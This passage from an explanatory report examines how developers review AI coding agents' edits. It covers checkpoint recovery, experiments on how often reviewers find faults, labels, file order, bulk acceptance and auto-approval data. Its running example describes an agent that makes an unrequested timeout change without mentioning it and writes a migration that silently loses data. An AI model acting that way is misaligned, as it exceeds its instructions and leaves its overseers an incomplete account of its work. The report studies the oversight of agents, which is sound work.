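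| Scheduling form | 29 | Failed | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | Failed | 2 |

A cruder restore point also worked for the navigation and diagnosis tasks, with 4 and 5 repeated actions respectively. In ordinary failures, DART did about as well as the simpler methods. The researchers also audited 47 of DART's recovery decisions, including some from two other kinds of task, and judged them all correct. DART had allowed recovery in 35 cases and blocked it in 12.

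Yang and colleagues call rerunning the whole task safe but wasteful, but it is safe only if repeating the task's external actions does no harm. In the calendar example, a full rerun would send a second set of invitations, so the agent would first have to cancel the old ones.

DART also needs a detailed description of the task in advance, including its steps, what each one passes on and which effects can't be undone. A person has to review that description. *AgentRewind* points out that this limits DART's use with open-ended agents, and a coding agent with a shell is among the most open-ended. DART recovers only from failures that produce a visible error, and the column migration didn't produce one.

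A developer can still apply the same test by hand. If colleagues have read the chat notice and changed their own code to use "tier", their completed work depends on the rename. Restoring "plan" in one project would break their code, even with a perfect checkpoint and a complete database backup. The developer should either tell them before undoing anything, or keep the new name and repair only the lost data.

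## How well people find faults in changes they review

A developer can undo an edit or restore a checkpoint only after noticing that something is wrong. The column migration produced no error, so unless someone notices the lost subscription levels in the change, customers will discover the loss later. Controlled experiments give some idea of how often reviewers notice faults, though most of these experiments studied code review websites, not editors.

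### What counts as scrutiny

Scrutiny means examining a change closely enough to have a real chance of finding a fault in it. A developer who opens a diff may still scroll past the line that matters, and one who understands exactly why the agent renamed a column may still miss the new timeout. Scrutiny also differs from trust, which is a belief that the change is probably right and which people can hold before a careful review, after one, or without one. Nor does clicking Keep require scrutiny, since a developer can do it without reading anything.

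Two developers might review the column rename. One reads every line of the migration, including `DROP COLUMN plan`, but believes the database carries the old values over to the new column. This developer will approve the migration however long they look at it. They had no real chance of finding the data loss, so by the definition, their reading was not scrutiny for that fault. It may still have been scrutiny for the timeout, which anyone can see in the diff.

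The other developer reads none of the code but runs the migration on a fresh database with two customers and checks that both still have their subscription levels. The check fails. Running a change is a way of examining it, so this developer did scrutinize the migration for data loss. But the test gives the same result whether the timeout is 5 seconds or 30, so they did not scrutinize the timeout.

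A developer can be credited with scrutinizing a change without having read the code. They will struggle to maintain it later, which is a good reason to read it, but maintenance is separate from finding faults. The claim that a developer scrutinized a change is therefore incomplete until we know which faults they could have found.

### Measuring scrutiny

The most direct measure is the share of planted faults that reviewers find. Researchers plant the faults so that they know how many there are to find. Even a careful reviewer can miss a fault by chance, so the measure needs many reviewers or many faults. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) shows that planting can work on a large scale. In the study, 917 students used AI-generated code with small planted faults, such as a changed operator or number, in 2,636 sessions. About 90% of the sessions ended in success, but that isn't a detection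 rate, since a student could presumably keep revising the code until it worked.

A study also has to count false alarms, meaning correct changes that the reviewer rejects or reports as faulty. Otherwise, a developer who undoes every change would get a perfect score.

Time per changed line can show that a review was too quick to be real, but not that it was good, because a slow reviewer may be confused or answering a message. Asking developers afterwards to explain what changed and what might break tests whether they understood the change. The developer who misunderstood `DROP COLUMN` would do quite well on most of those questions, while the one who ran the test would do badly, so the questions are best used alongside the count of faults found.

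The acceptance rate, the share of changes that developers keep, is much easier to collect, but it measures none of these things. Suppose the new timeout is the only fault among the 14 hunks:

| What the developer does | Acceptance rate | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything unread | 100% | 0 of 1 | 0 of 13 |
| Undoes only the timeout | 93% | 1 of 1 | 0 of 13 |
| Undoes only the reformatted function | 93% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 13 |
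| Undoes everything | 0% | 1 of 1 | 13 of 13 |

The two developers in the middle have the same acceptance rate, although one found the fault and the other left it in. If the agent had made no mistakes, keeping every change would have been right no matter how carefully the developer reviewed them. An editor may also count a hunk as accepted when the developer keeps it and then corrects it by hand.

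Acceptance also depends on habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions in industry and found that developers and projects with a history of accepting suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. These suggestions were short completions that appear in grey as the developer types, so the pattern may differ for an agent's edits. Even so, a team's 95% acceptance rate could reflect a good agent, easy tasks or a habit of accepting changes.

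### Where reviewers look when code is labelled as AI-written

Labelling an agent's code in the editor could help if it makes developers review the code more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how people read code. The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 organizations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

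All the code came from open-source projects and predated October 2021, so people had written it. The researchers labelled certain passages in two of each participant's four files as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a tool they had made up, and added an invented prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without a label. Any difference in how participants read the passages therefore came from what they believed about the code.

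Participants looked at labelled code for longer, except when the passage was very short. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on one 25-line passage, raising it from 1 second per line to roughly 1.6. For six lines with nested conditions, the label raised the time from about 15 seconds to 20.

The researchers also measured saccades, the eye's jumps between resting points. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading and long ones skimming. The label made no credible difference to the length of the jumps, even though many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time but were no more thorough.

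It is unknown whether the extra time helped participants find faults. The researchers planted faults in every file but did not measure how many the participants found, and told them that nobody would assess their performance. The word "scrutiny" in the paper's title refers to the length of eye movements, which is at best an indirect sign of scrutiny as defined here. Someone who reads at the same pace but goes over a condition twice might well catch more. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which longer looks at faulty code were associated with finding more faults. But participants could also have spent the extra seconds in doubt, or wondering why an AI would write the passage that way.

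The files were also easier to understand than most agent changes. Each was new and self-contained, so participants didn't have to compare old and new versions or follow a change from one file to another.

Fourteen participants used the prompt that came with the label. Some read it as background, while others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to see if they matched. Checking the code against the prompt could be useful in an editor, where the developer already knows what they asked for. A developer who checks each hunk against "rename the column" has a reason to stop at a new timeout. This check wouldn't help with the migration, which appears to do exactly what the developer asked.

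### Accepting a wrong revision

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the accept-or-reject decision people make in an editor. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit written in response to a reviewer's comment. Sites such as GitHub let people accept or reject such a revision with one click. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the source, and took into account whether the revision was correct.

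They sorted the decisions into three kinds: appropriate compliance (accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one), over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) and under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). This solves much of the problem with acceptance rates, because a participant who accepts every revision avoids under-compliance but is counted as over-compliant on every incorrect one.

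In the study by Singh and colleagues, participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. An "AI-written" label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. The label could still have a small effect, but the results give little reason to expect it to protect developers from bad edits. Complexity matters more, and Keep and Undo buttons don't show how complex a hunk is.

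But a correct decision doesn't always show that someone examined the revision carefully. If half the revisions are correct, someone who flips a coin will be right half the time. The experiment also concerned a single revision proposed in response to a specific comment, so participants knew what it was supposed to fix. A developer looking at 14 hunks must first work out which ones need thought.

Other experiments with labels have produced mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. In a 2020 study, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In another study, 28 students validated and repaired code, and those who knew that a language model had written it put more effort into some checks and performed better. Knowing the source may have helped there because repairing code gives people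 a reason to run it and look for what is wrong.

Labels can also change how people look at code without changing what they decide. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 37 students as they reviewed patches labelled by priority and by the author's seniority. High priority affected how long the students spent on a patch and how they rated it, but not whether they accepted it. Seniority affected where they looked but not how well they performed, so tracking gaze is a poor substitute for counting the faults reviewers find.

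### What reviewers say they require

Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking them matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Nearly 65% said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
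|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence: reasoning through the critical cases oneself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough evidence: tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents could value tests and still not consider them sufficient, so the second and fourth rows need not contradict each other. Some complained that AI-written tests were superficial. An agent that writes both the migration and its test may make the same assumption in both, for example by testing on a table with no customers.

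Respondents reported using about three methods on average to check code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. For AI-written code, they mainly replaced trusting the author's reasoning and asking for clarification with testing the code and rewriting it themselves. This is sensible if they do it in practice.

The survey can't show whether respondents review AI code more thoroughly, because it measured neither their behaviour nor the faults they found. Respondents also answered both sets of questions, so they could see that the researchers were comparing the two, and few people would want to say that they approve AI code without checking it properly. The eye-tracking study gives another reason for caution, since its participants also described themselves as more thorough with AI code.

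The survey covered pull requests, where the reviewer is often not the person who instructed the agent. Most respondents said that the expertise of whoever instructed the agent affected their trust. In an editor, the same developer usually instructs the agent and reviews its changes. They know what they asked for better than a colleague would, but no second person is there to notice if the request itself was a mistake.

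Of the 158 respondents who said AI-written code was harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and its constraints, and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. The faulty migration fits both descriptions, because its two commands are valid SQL but whether they do harm depends on what is in the table.

### The order of the files

The best evidence on the faults people actually find is older than today's coding agents. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines. Unknown to the participants, two of the files each contained a planted fault. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so the researchers renamed the files to show a given fault in the first file to one group and in the last file to the other.

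One fault was a missed boundary case. According to the comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a discount, but the code tested for levels above 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost. The researchers counted a fault as found only if the participant left a remark near it that clearly described the problem.

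| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missed boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

When the file with the boundary-case fault came first, 34 people found the fault and 22 missed it. When the file came last, 18 found it and 32 missed it. The odds of finding it were 64% lower, and the share of people who found it fell from 61% to 36%. The difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether order matters less for that kind of fault or the sample just happened to make it look that way.

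Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet after seeing where the faults were, almost three-quarters said the order of the files had not affected whether they found them.

Even in the better position, people missed many faults. They found 102 of 212, or 48%, and 30 of the 106 participants found neither of their two. The files were short and the mistakes were common, and the researchers had already excluded people who left no remarks and spent under ten minutes. Reviewers at work might do better because they know the project and have to work with the result, or worse because they are in a hurry. The experiment did not examine false alarms, so we can't tell how many of the participants' other remarks were mistaken.

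The effect of order probably also applies in code editors, although nobody seems to have tested it there. VS Code, for example, takes the developer from one pending change to the next, so the developer would reach a new timeout in the last of the 8 files late in the review.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for an effect of file order in project histories. They examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked whether each file later appeared in a bug fix. The share of files that did so rose only from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth. This measure is rough because a later fix may be for a fault unrelated to the reviewed change. The high shares suggest that this happens often, which would hide some of the real effect of order. The study also can't separate order from other differences between files, since files with names late in the alphabet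 may contain different kinds of code.

In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers thought alphabetical order was best, and 63.9% expressed concern or uncertainty about missing bugs because of it. Developers seem more willing to accept that order matters in general than that it caused them to miss a particular fault.

### The size of the change

Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that each extra file in a change reduced by about 8.7% the odds that a given file received any comment. If that rate is constant, the odds for each file in an 11-file change like the column rename are less than half those in a 2-file change.

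Comments are a weak sign of scrutiny, so they don't establish that reviewers find fewer faults in large changes. A reviewer may comment on a variable name and miss a bug in the same code, or read a correct file closely and have nothing to say. Files that later appeared in bug fixes had been somewhat more likely to receive a comment. Reviewers may have sensed which files were difficult without finding what was wrong with them.

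The link between pull request size and later bug fixes was also uneven. Over 60% of the files in pull requests with 2 or 3 files later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 35% in those with 10 files and over 59% in those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that small changes give reviewers too little context and large ones give them too much to read. Such a sharp dip around 10 files could also come from the mix of projects in the data, so it isn't a good reason to ask an agent to change ten files at a time.

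*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that AI reviewers also do worse on larger diffs, with about 41% lower odds of detecting a bug. Their odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowing the project, checking other files or running the program. People don't necessarily fail in the same way, but the second result fits the column rename, where the diff shows the new timeout but not the data loss.

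### No direct comparison of review interfaces

No published experiment appears to have tested whether developers find more faults with Keep and Undo buttons on each hunk than with a diff of the whole session. Such a test would give the same faulty agent change to developers using each interface. There also appears to be no such comparison between asking before each edit and reviewing edits afterwards. Claims that one of these designs makes developers more careful therefore rest on indirect evidence.

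The closest earlier studies are of ordinary code review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several. In one, 11 practitioners and students reviewed code with a tool that shows which parts of a program a change may affect. They worked quickly and found more bugs with the tool. In another, 18 students reviewed changes with and without having them automatically split by purpose. Adding game elements to a review tool made no difference to review quality among 183 students.

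*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) compared how 28 developers reviewed large changes and the same changes divided into coherent parts. Those with the divided changes reported fewer false problems but did not find more real ones, though a study this small could have missed a modest improvement. The result is a reason not to assume that splitting an agent's work into smaller pieces helps reviewers find more faults. An editor's hunks are also usually less coherent than the parts in that experiment.

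Chou and colleagues and Sahni and colleagues both studied program maps, but neither group measured the share of planted faults that participants found.

A useful experiment would plant several kinds of fault in one agent change. For the column rename, these could be four faults: an unrequested timeout that is visible in a single hunk, a missed rename that shows up only when two files are compared, a migration that loses data, and a mistake in a test data file that a script rewrote. The last would be hard to find in any interface that lists only edits made through edit tools. Participants should be allowed to run the code, because otherwise the experiment would measure only how well they find faults by reading.

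A study comparing interfaces would also need many reviewers. By the usual calculation, reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 60% takes nearly 400 reviewers per interface if each person reviews a single fault. Giving each reviewer several faults would reduce that number, but the groups of 8 in the study by Chou and colleagues would still be far too small.

Reviewing each hunk separately and reviewing one diff of the whole session could both plausibly help developers find faults. Deciding on each hunk makes the developer go to every change, including one as small as a changed timeout. A whole-session diff makes it easier to see that a file still uses the old name of a renamed column. The first advantage could be lost if the developer starts clicking through hunks without reading them, and the second if the developer never opens the diff.

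## Whether these interfaces encourage bulk acceptance

Bulk acceptance means keeping many changes by one act, or by default, without examining each. The argument that code editors encourage it has five steps:

1. Agents produce more changes than developers can read closely.
2. Cheap undo lowers the apparent cost of accepting unread work.
3. Defaults and all-at-once buttons make acceptance the easiest act.
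4. Developers therefore accept changes they have not examined.
5. Some faults then surface after undo has stopped helping.

A developer with too much code to read would skip some of it in any program. The editor is at most partly responsible, unless easy undo or the design of the buttons makes developers read less than they otherwise would.

### The volume of changes

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of whom use them daily. Of these developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and rushed answers.

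Goel and colleagues found that, outside test files, agents' individual changes were only 1.09 times as long as developers'. Agents' changes are difficult to review mainly because an agent can produce the next one within minutes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from developers' own accounts, using a language model to label the claims in 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads. In this theory, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply because they have less time and lose the motivation to review well. One source wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a sprint (a work period of a few weeks) is "skimming, not reading". Other factors in the theory are clean, idiomatic code, which makes reviewers less attentive, and scepticism about AI, which makes them more attentive.

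Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources include many early adopters and companies with products to sell, and some of the posts may themselves be AI-written. The sources show how developers explain shallow review, but not how common it is.

Developers could also avoid the problem by asking the agent for less. The editor doesn't force them to start a second task before reading the result of the first, but an employer might. One respondent to the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues complained that the agent added too many lines per change and that the team was "very pressured to use it".

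### What reading is worth when undo is cheap

Cline's documentation recommends letting the agent move fast and using checkpoints to roll back if necessary, instead of "carefully reviewing every change before approving". It adds, "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero."

A simple model shows when that advice would be right. Suppose that:

- reading a change takes *r* minutes
- the change contains a fault with probability *p*
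- reading finds the fault, if there is one, with probability *d*
- a fault costs *L* minutes if the developer finds it late
- undoing it now costs *u* minutes.

A developer who doesn't read the change can expect to lose *p* · *L* minutes. One who does read it spends *r* minutes, plus *u* if reading finds a fault and *L* if there is a fault that reading misses. The expected total is *r* + *p* · *d* · *u* + *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L*. Reading therefore pays if

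*r* < *p* · *d* · (*L* − *u*).

With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.5, *L* = 120 and *u* = 2, the limit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 118 = 5.9 minutes. If *L* is only 10, the limit is 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. At 20 seconds per hunk, the 14 hunks of the column rename take 4.7 minutes to read, so reading them pays in the first case but not in the second. (The value of *d* is realistic, since reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues found 48% of the planted faults.)

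An undo button that only lowers *u* makes reading slightly more worthwhile, because finding a fault early then saves more time. If undoing took 10 minutes instead of 2, the limit would be 5.5 minutes instead of 5.9. Cline's advice depends on lowering *L*, the time lost when the fault is found late. A checkpoint does that only if it covers the damage and the developer notices the fault while restoring is still practical.

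Suppose a late fault costs 10 minutes when a restore can fix it and 120 minutes when it can't:

| Faults that a later restore can fix | Average cost of a late fault | Longest reading time that pays |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Half | 65 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| None | 120 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

Cline's claim fits the first row. A developer who believes it when only half the faults are fixable will skip reading that would have been worth the time. This is the most plausible way for easy undo to mislead people, because a Restore button doesn't show what it leaves unrestored, such as the local database.

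Under the model, it can also be worth reading some parts of a change and not others. The migration in the column rename takes half a minute to read. If a mistake in it could lose the developer a working day of 480 minutes, reading it is worthwhile for up to 23.9 minutes, even with the same 10% chance of a fault.

The model includes only the developer's own time. If the new 5-second timeout makes customers' payments fail, most of the harm falls on other people, and a developer who ignores this harm will read too little. The model also leaves out what the developer learns from reading, which may save time on the next change.

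There is little evidence on whether easy undo makes developers read less of an agent's changes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 34 mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, such as rollback and checkpoints, while 115 mentioned reliability. So some developers say they would supervise less if undo were better, but the survey did not compare how they review with and without it.

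For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they knew. The participants had heard about checkpoints in a warm-up exercise but returned to a checkpoint in only 15% of the issues. They usually asked the agent to correct its work instead. Checkpoints could still make developers read changes less carefully, since people may take more risks when they know they can go back, even if they never do.

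Cline's full advice is also more careful than the sentence about skipping review, because it only postpones the review. In its suggested workflow, the developer turns on automatic approval, lets the agent finish and then reviews the final result. Cline also recommends comparing the changes before committing them to Git.

### Defaults, buttons and repeated prompts

Where Cursor keeps edits automatically, a developer accepts them by doing nothing. In the forum thread *Code review specific to the agent thread*, the user bernatfortet complained that Cursor's review list was missing files or showing them as already accepted, and called this a regression that "nudges people to blindly accept code". Turning on Inline Diffs brought the diffs back, but Cursor still seemed to accept some changes automatically a couple of times a day.

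This user, though, went back to reading the code in a Git diff viewer rather than accepting it blindly. Reading it there took more work, so in the model's terms the interface had raised *r*. A developer who trusted the agent more or had less time might have stopped reading instead, but one complaint isn't enough to estimate how many developers do.

The best data on defaults concern action approval, not edits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code prompted users to approve every action by default, so these users had deliberately turned the prompts off. The default could have caused that choice only if the frequent prompts annoyed them.

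In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites as reasons that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic thinks many users were approving by reflex. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or plans may be wrong more often.

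Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This result weakens the case for replacing all-at-once buttons with a separate question about each change. A developer who clicks Approve 50 times without reading is still accepting changes in bulk, but more slowly. But the testers had less to lose than a developer would, because they were working in a test environment with no projects of their own. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was defending its new default, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

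Developers may stay more attentive when reviewing hunks than when answering permission prompts, because a hunk lets them compare the new code with the old. None of these studies measured whether people become less careful after pressing Keep many times.

### How much developers accept unexamined

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspect diffs when reviewing an agent's code, and 52% said they carefully review most or all of it. Half agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly tended to feel more pressure to keep up with other people, though the correlation was weak.

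That is the most direct admission in any of these studies, but it isn't quite an admission of bulk acceptance, because a developer can read every line of a change and still not fully understand it.

The survey also asked how often developers approve seven types of agent action without close review:

| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all agent-written code | 61% |
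| Other developers | 67% |

The difference could easily be due to chance, but people who inspect diffs reported less unexamined approval for four types of action: reading secrets, accessing sensitive data, changing production or deployment settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Some approval without close review is reasonable, since a developer may have seen the same harmless command a hundred times. But a developer who carefully reviewed all 14 hunks of the column rename could still have approved the migration, which did the most damage, without looking at it.

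Kumar and colleagues observed developers directly rather than relying on their memories. Participants watched the agent as it worked for 84% of their prompts. For 23% of prompts, they watched but checked neither the diff nor the agent's explanation afterwards. They read the diffs after 67% of the responses that changed code, and rejected changes only 10% of the time.

The participants did not go back to the diff after about one in three code changes. A researcher was present, which may have made them more careful than usual, and most had never used Cursor, which may have made them less efficient. The study dates from early 2025, when agents made more mistakes and worked in shorter steps.

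*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers agent sessions at a much larger scale. By September 2026, its dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers had agreed to log their work. On average, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers left out most of the rest.

The researchers call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and collaborative if it wrote some but less than that:

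| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent code that reached a commit | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 25.0% | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, or nearly all agent | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

More of the agent's code survives in vibe-coding sessions than in other sessions. Baumann and colleagues warn that this could mean either that the agent's work suited the request better or that the developer examined it less. The definition of vibe coding may also explain part of the difference, because a developer who rewrites some of the agent's lines by hand lowers the survival rate and can move the session out of the vibe-coding group.

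Pull requests raise the same difficulty, because one accepted without modification may have had a careful review that found nothing to change, or no review at all. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that developers accepted about 74% of successful agent pull requests without modifying them. Core developers, the main contributors to a project, modified 28.3% of the ones they accepted, and other developers modified 23.5%.

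### Faults that surface after undo has stopped helping

How much a developer can undo after finding a fault depends on more than whether the editor has an undo button. In experiments with files, Git, a small database and browsers, Waghmare and Sufi (2026, *Can You Undo It?*) found that recovery depended on what had been saved beforehand, what had changed since, how the editor stored its data and which recovery method the user chose. In a project under active development, all of these conditions can become less favorable to recovery over time.

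A developer who opens a customer's page might notice the subscription levels missing after the column rename that same afternoon. The timeout change could go unnoticed until a payment service slows down a month later. By then, some products will have deleted the checkpoint. Git would still have the old value of 30, so a developer could correct the file in a minute, but that wouldn't bring back the customers whose payments had failed.

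Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic used a model to assess almost a million individual tool calls from programs built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This estimate doesn't count reversible edits that cause irreversible harm, like the timeout. Even one call can do serious damage, as the data losses described earlier show.

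Security flaws are the clearest example of faults that can stay hidden after a commit. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that looks for risky patterns in code, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits added about three times as many warnings per line as collaborative ones, and almost four times as many as commits written by developers alone. Some of these warnings may be false alarms, and vibe coding may be more common in kinds of software that trigger more warnings.

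Even if every finding is a real flaw, the developer may have read the code and missed the flaw, as reviewers in experiments often do. The argument against bulk acceptance holds only if reading has a fair chance of finding the flaw. When only a security specialist would recognize it, most developers' chance of finding it by reading, *d*, may be close to zero. An automatic scan would then help more than pressing Keep on one hunk at a time.

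### Steering, testing and one review before committing

Developers can examine an agent's work without using the buttons, by correcting the agent as it goes, trying out the result and reading a single diff before committing. For developers who work this way, clicking Keep All only clears the review controls from the screen.

There is good evidence that many developers steer their agents. In the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure on 50.2% of prompts. The rate was roughly the same in vibe coding, where people leave all the writing to the agent. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. About half said one reason to intervene is that the agent has changed more than they asked for, as it did with the timeout and the reformatted function.

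The participants Kumar and colleagues observed rejected few changes, but 52% of their prompts for code changes asked the agent to refine something it had already done. Most of this criticism would not show up in a count of clicks on Accept. Participants who steered the agent by dividing an issue into smaller requests resolved 83% of their issues to their own satisfaction, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. That difference is suggestive at best, because there were only 33 issues in all and participants chose their own approach.

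Anthropic found that users also interrupt Claude Code more as they gain experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. It concludes that they shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but remained low. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who stop after 10, so the increase may not mean that anyone changed their habits.

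Testing can make it reasonable to read less. In the earlier model, a change has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and a fault found late takes up 120 minutes. If running the application for a minute would reveal 30% of faults and nothing goes wrong, the chance of a fault drops to about 7%. Reading the change then saves time on average only if it takes less than 4.3 minutes, so a developer could sensibly skip reading the column rename, which takes 4.7 minutes. This assumes that reading is as likely to catch the remaining faults as it was to catch faults before the run. If the remaining faults are mainly ones that a quick run can't reveal, such as the timeout, reading may be worth more than calculated here.

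Reviewing once before committing also saves work. About 40% of agent-written code in SWE-chat never reached a commit, so a developer who reviews every edit as it is made reads a lot of code that won't be kept. The final Git diff also shows scripted changes to tracked files, which an editor's list of pending edits leaves out.

Colleagues may then examine the change again in a pull request. Agarwal et al. found that over half of merged agent pull requests in public GitHub projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the share for pull requests written by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

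The pull request figures are less reassuring about independent review. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5% for human pull requests. Whether agent pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time.

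Reviewing later is hardest to justify for faults that don't attract attention. A failing test prompts a correction, but nothing alerts the developer when an agent cuts a timeout without mentioning it. Watching live also becomes impractical when several agents run at once. A final review could catch the timeout, but by then the developer may have a day's changes to read in one diff. None of these studies measured how many developers who accept everything in the editor read the diff before committing.

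### Whether the interface is the cause

Most of this evidence compares developers who chose to work in different ways. Those who inspect diffs approve fewer risky actions without reading them, but they may simply be more careful people. Showing diffs to other developers might not make them behave the same way.

Another result from the survey shows how such comparisons can mislead. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concern involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incident or concern. Hearing about a security incident is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

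Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a chatbot to help them build a small web game. The agent proposed edits to their code as diffs to accept or reject, while the chatbot only supplied short, generic examples. Students with the agent did better on the task and finished faster, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Because the study assigned the tools at random, these differences are less likely to reflect the habits of people who choose to use agents.

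This experiment shows that using an agent reduced understanding, and that being able to accept or reject diffs didn't make up for it. It doesn't show that the accept button was responsible, because the groups also differed in who wrote the code. Among the students with the agent, those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. But the students chose how to review, and those with less background knowledge also understood less, so some may have accepted everything because they couldn't follow the code.

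To find out whether an interface encourages bulk acceptance, researchers would have to vary only the interface. Chou and colleagues did this for their program map, and the same design would work for a Keep All button, automatic keeping or a checkpoint. Researchers would also have to record what participants examined and which faults they found, not just what they accepted.

Changes to real products could also provide evidence. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default, first for individual and team plans, and left it optional for large organizations. Comparing the two groups before and after that date could show how the default affected their work, provided no other change affected only one group. Cursor 3 would be harder to study this way because the Agents Window arrived in the same release and some users had themselves turned on automatic keeping.
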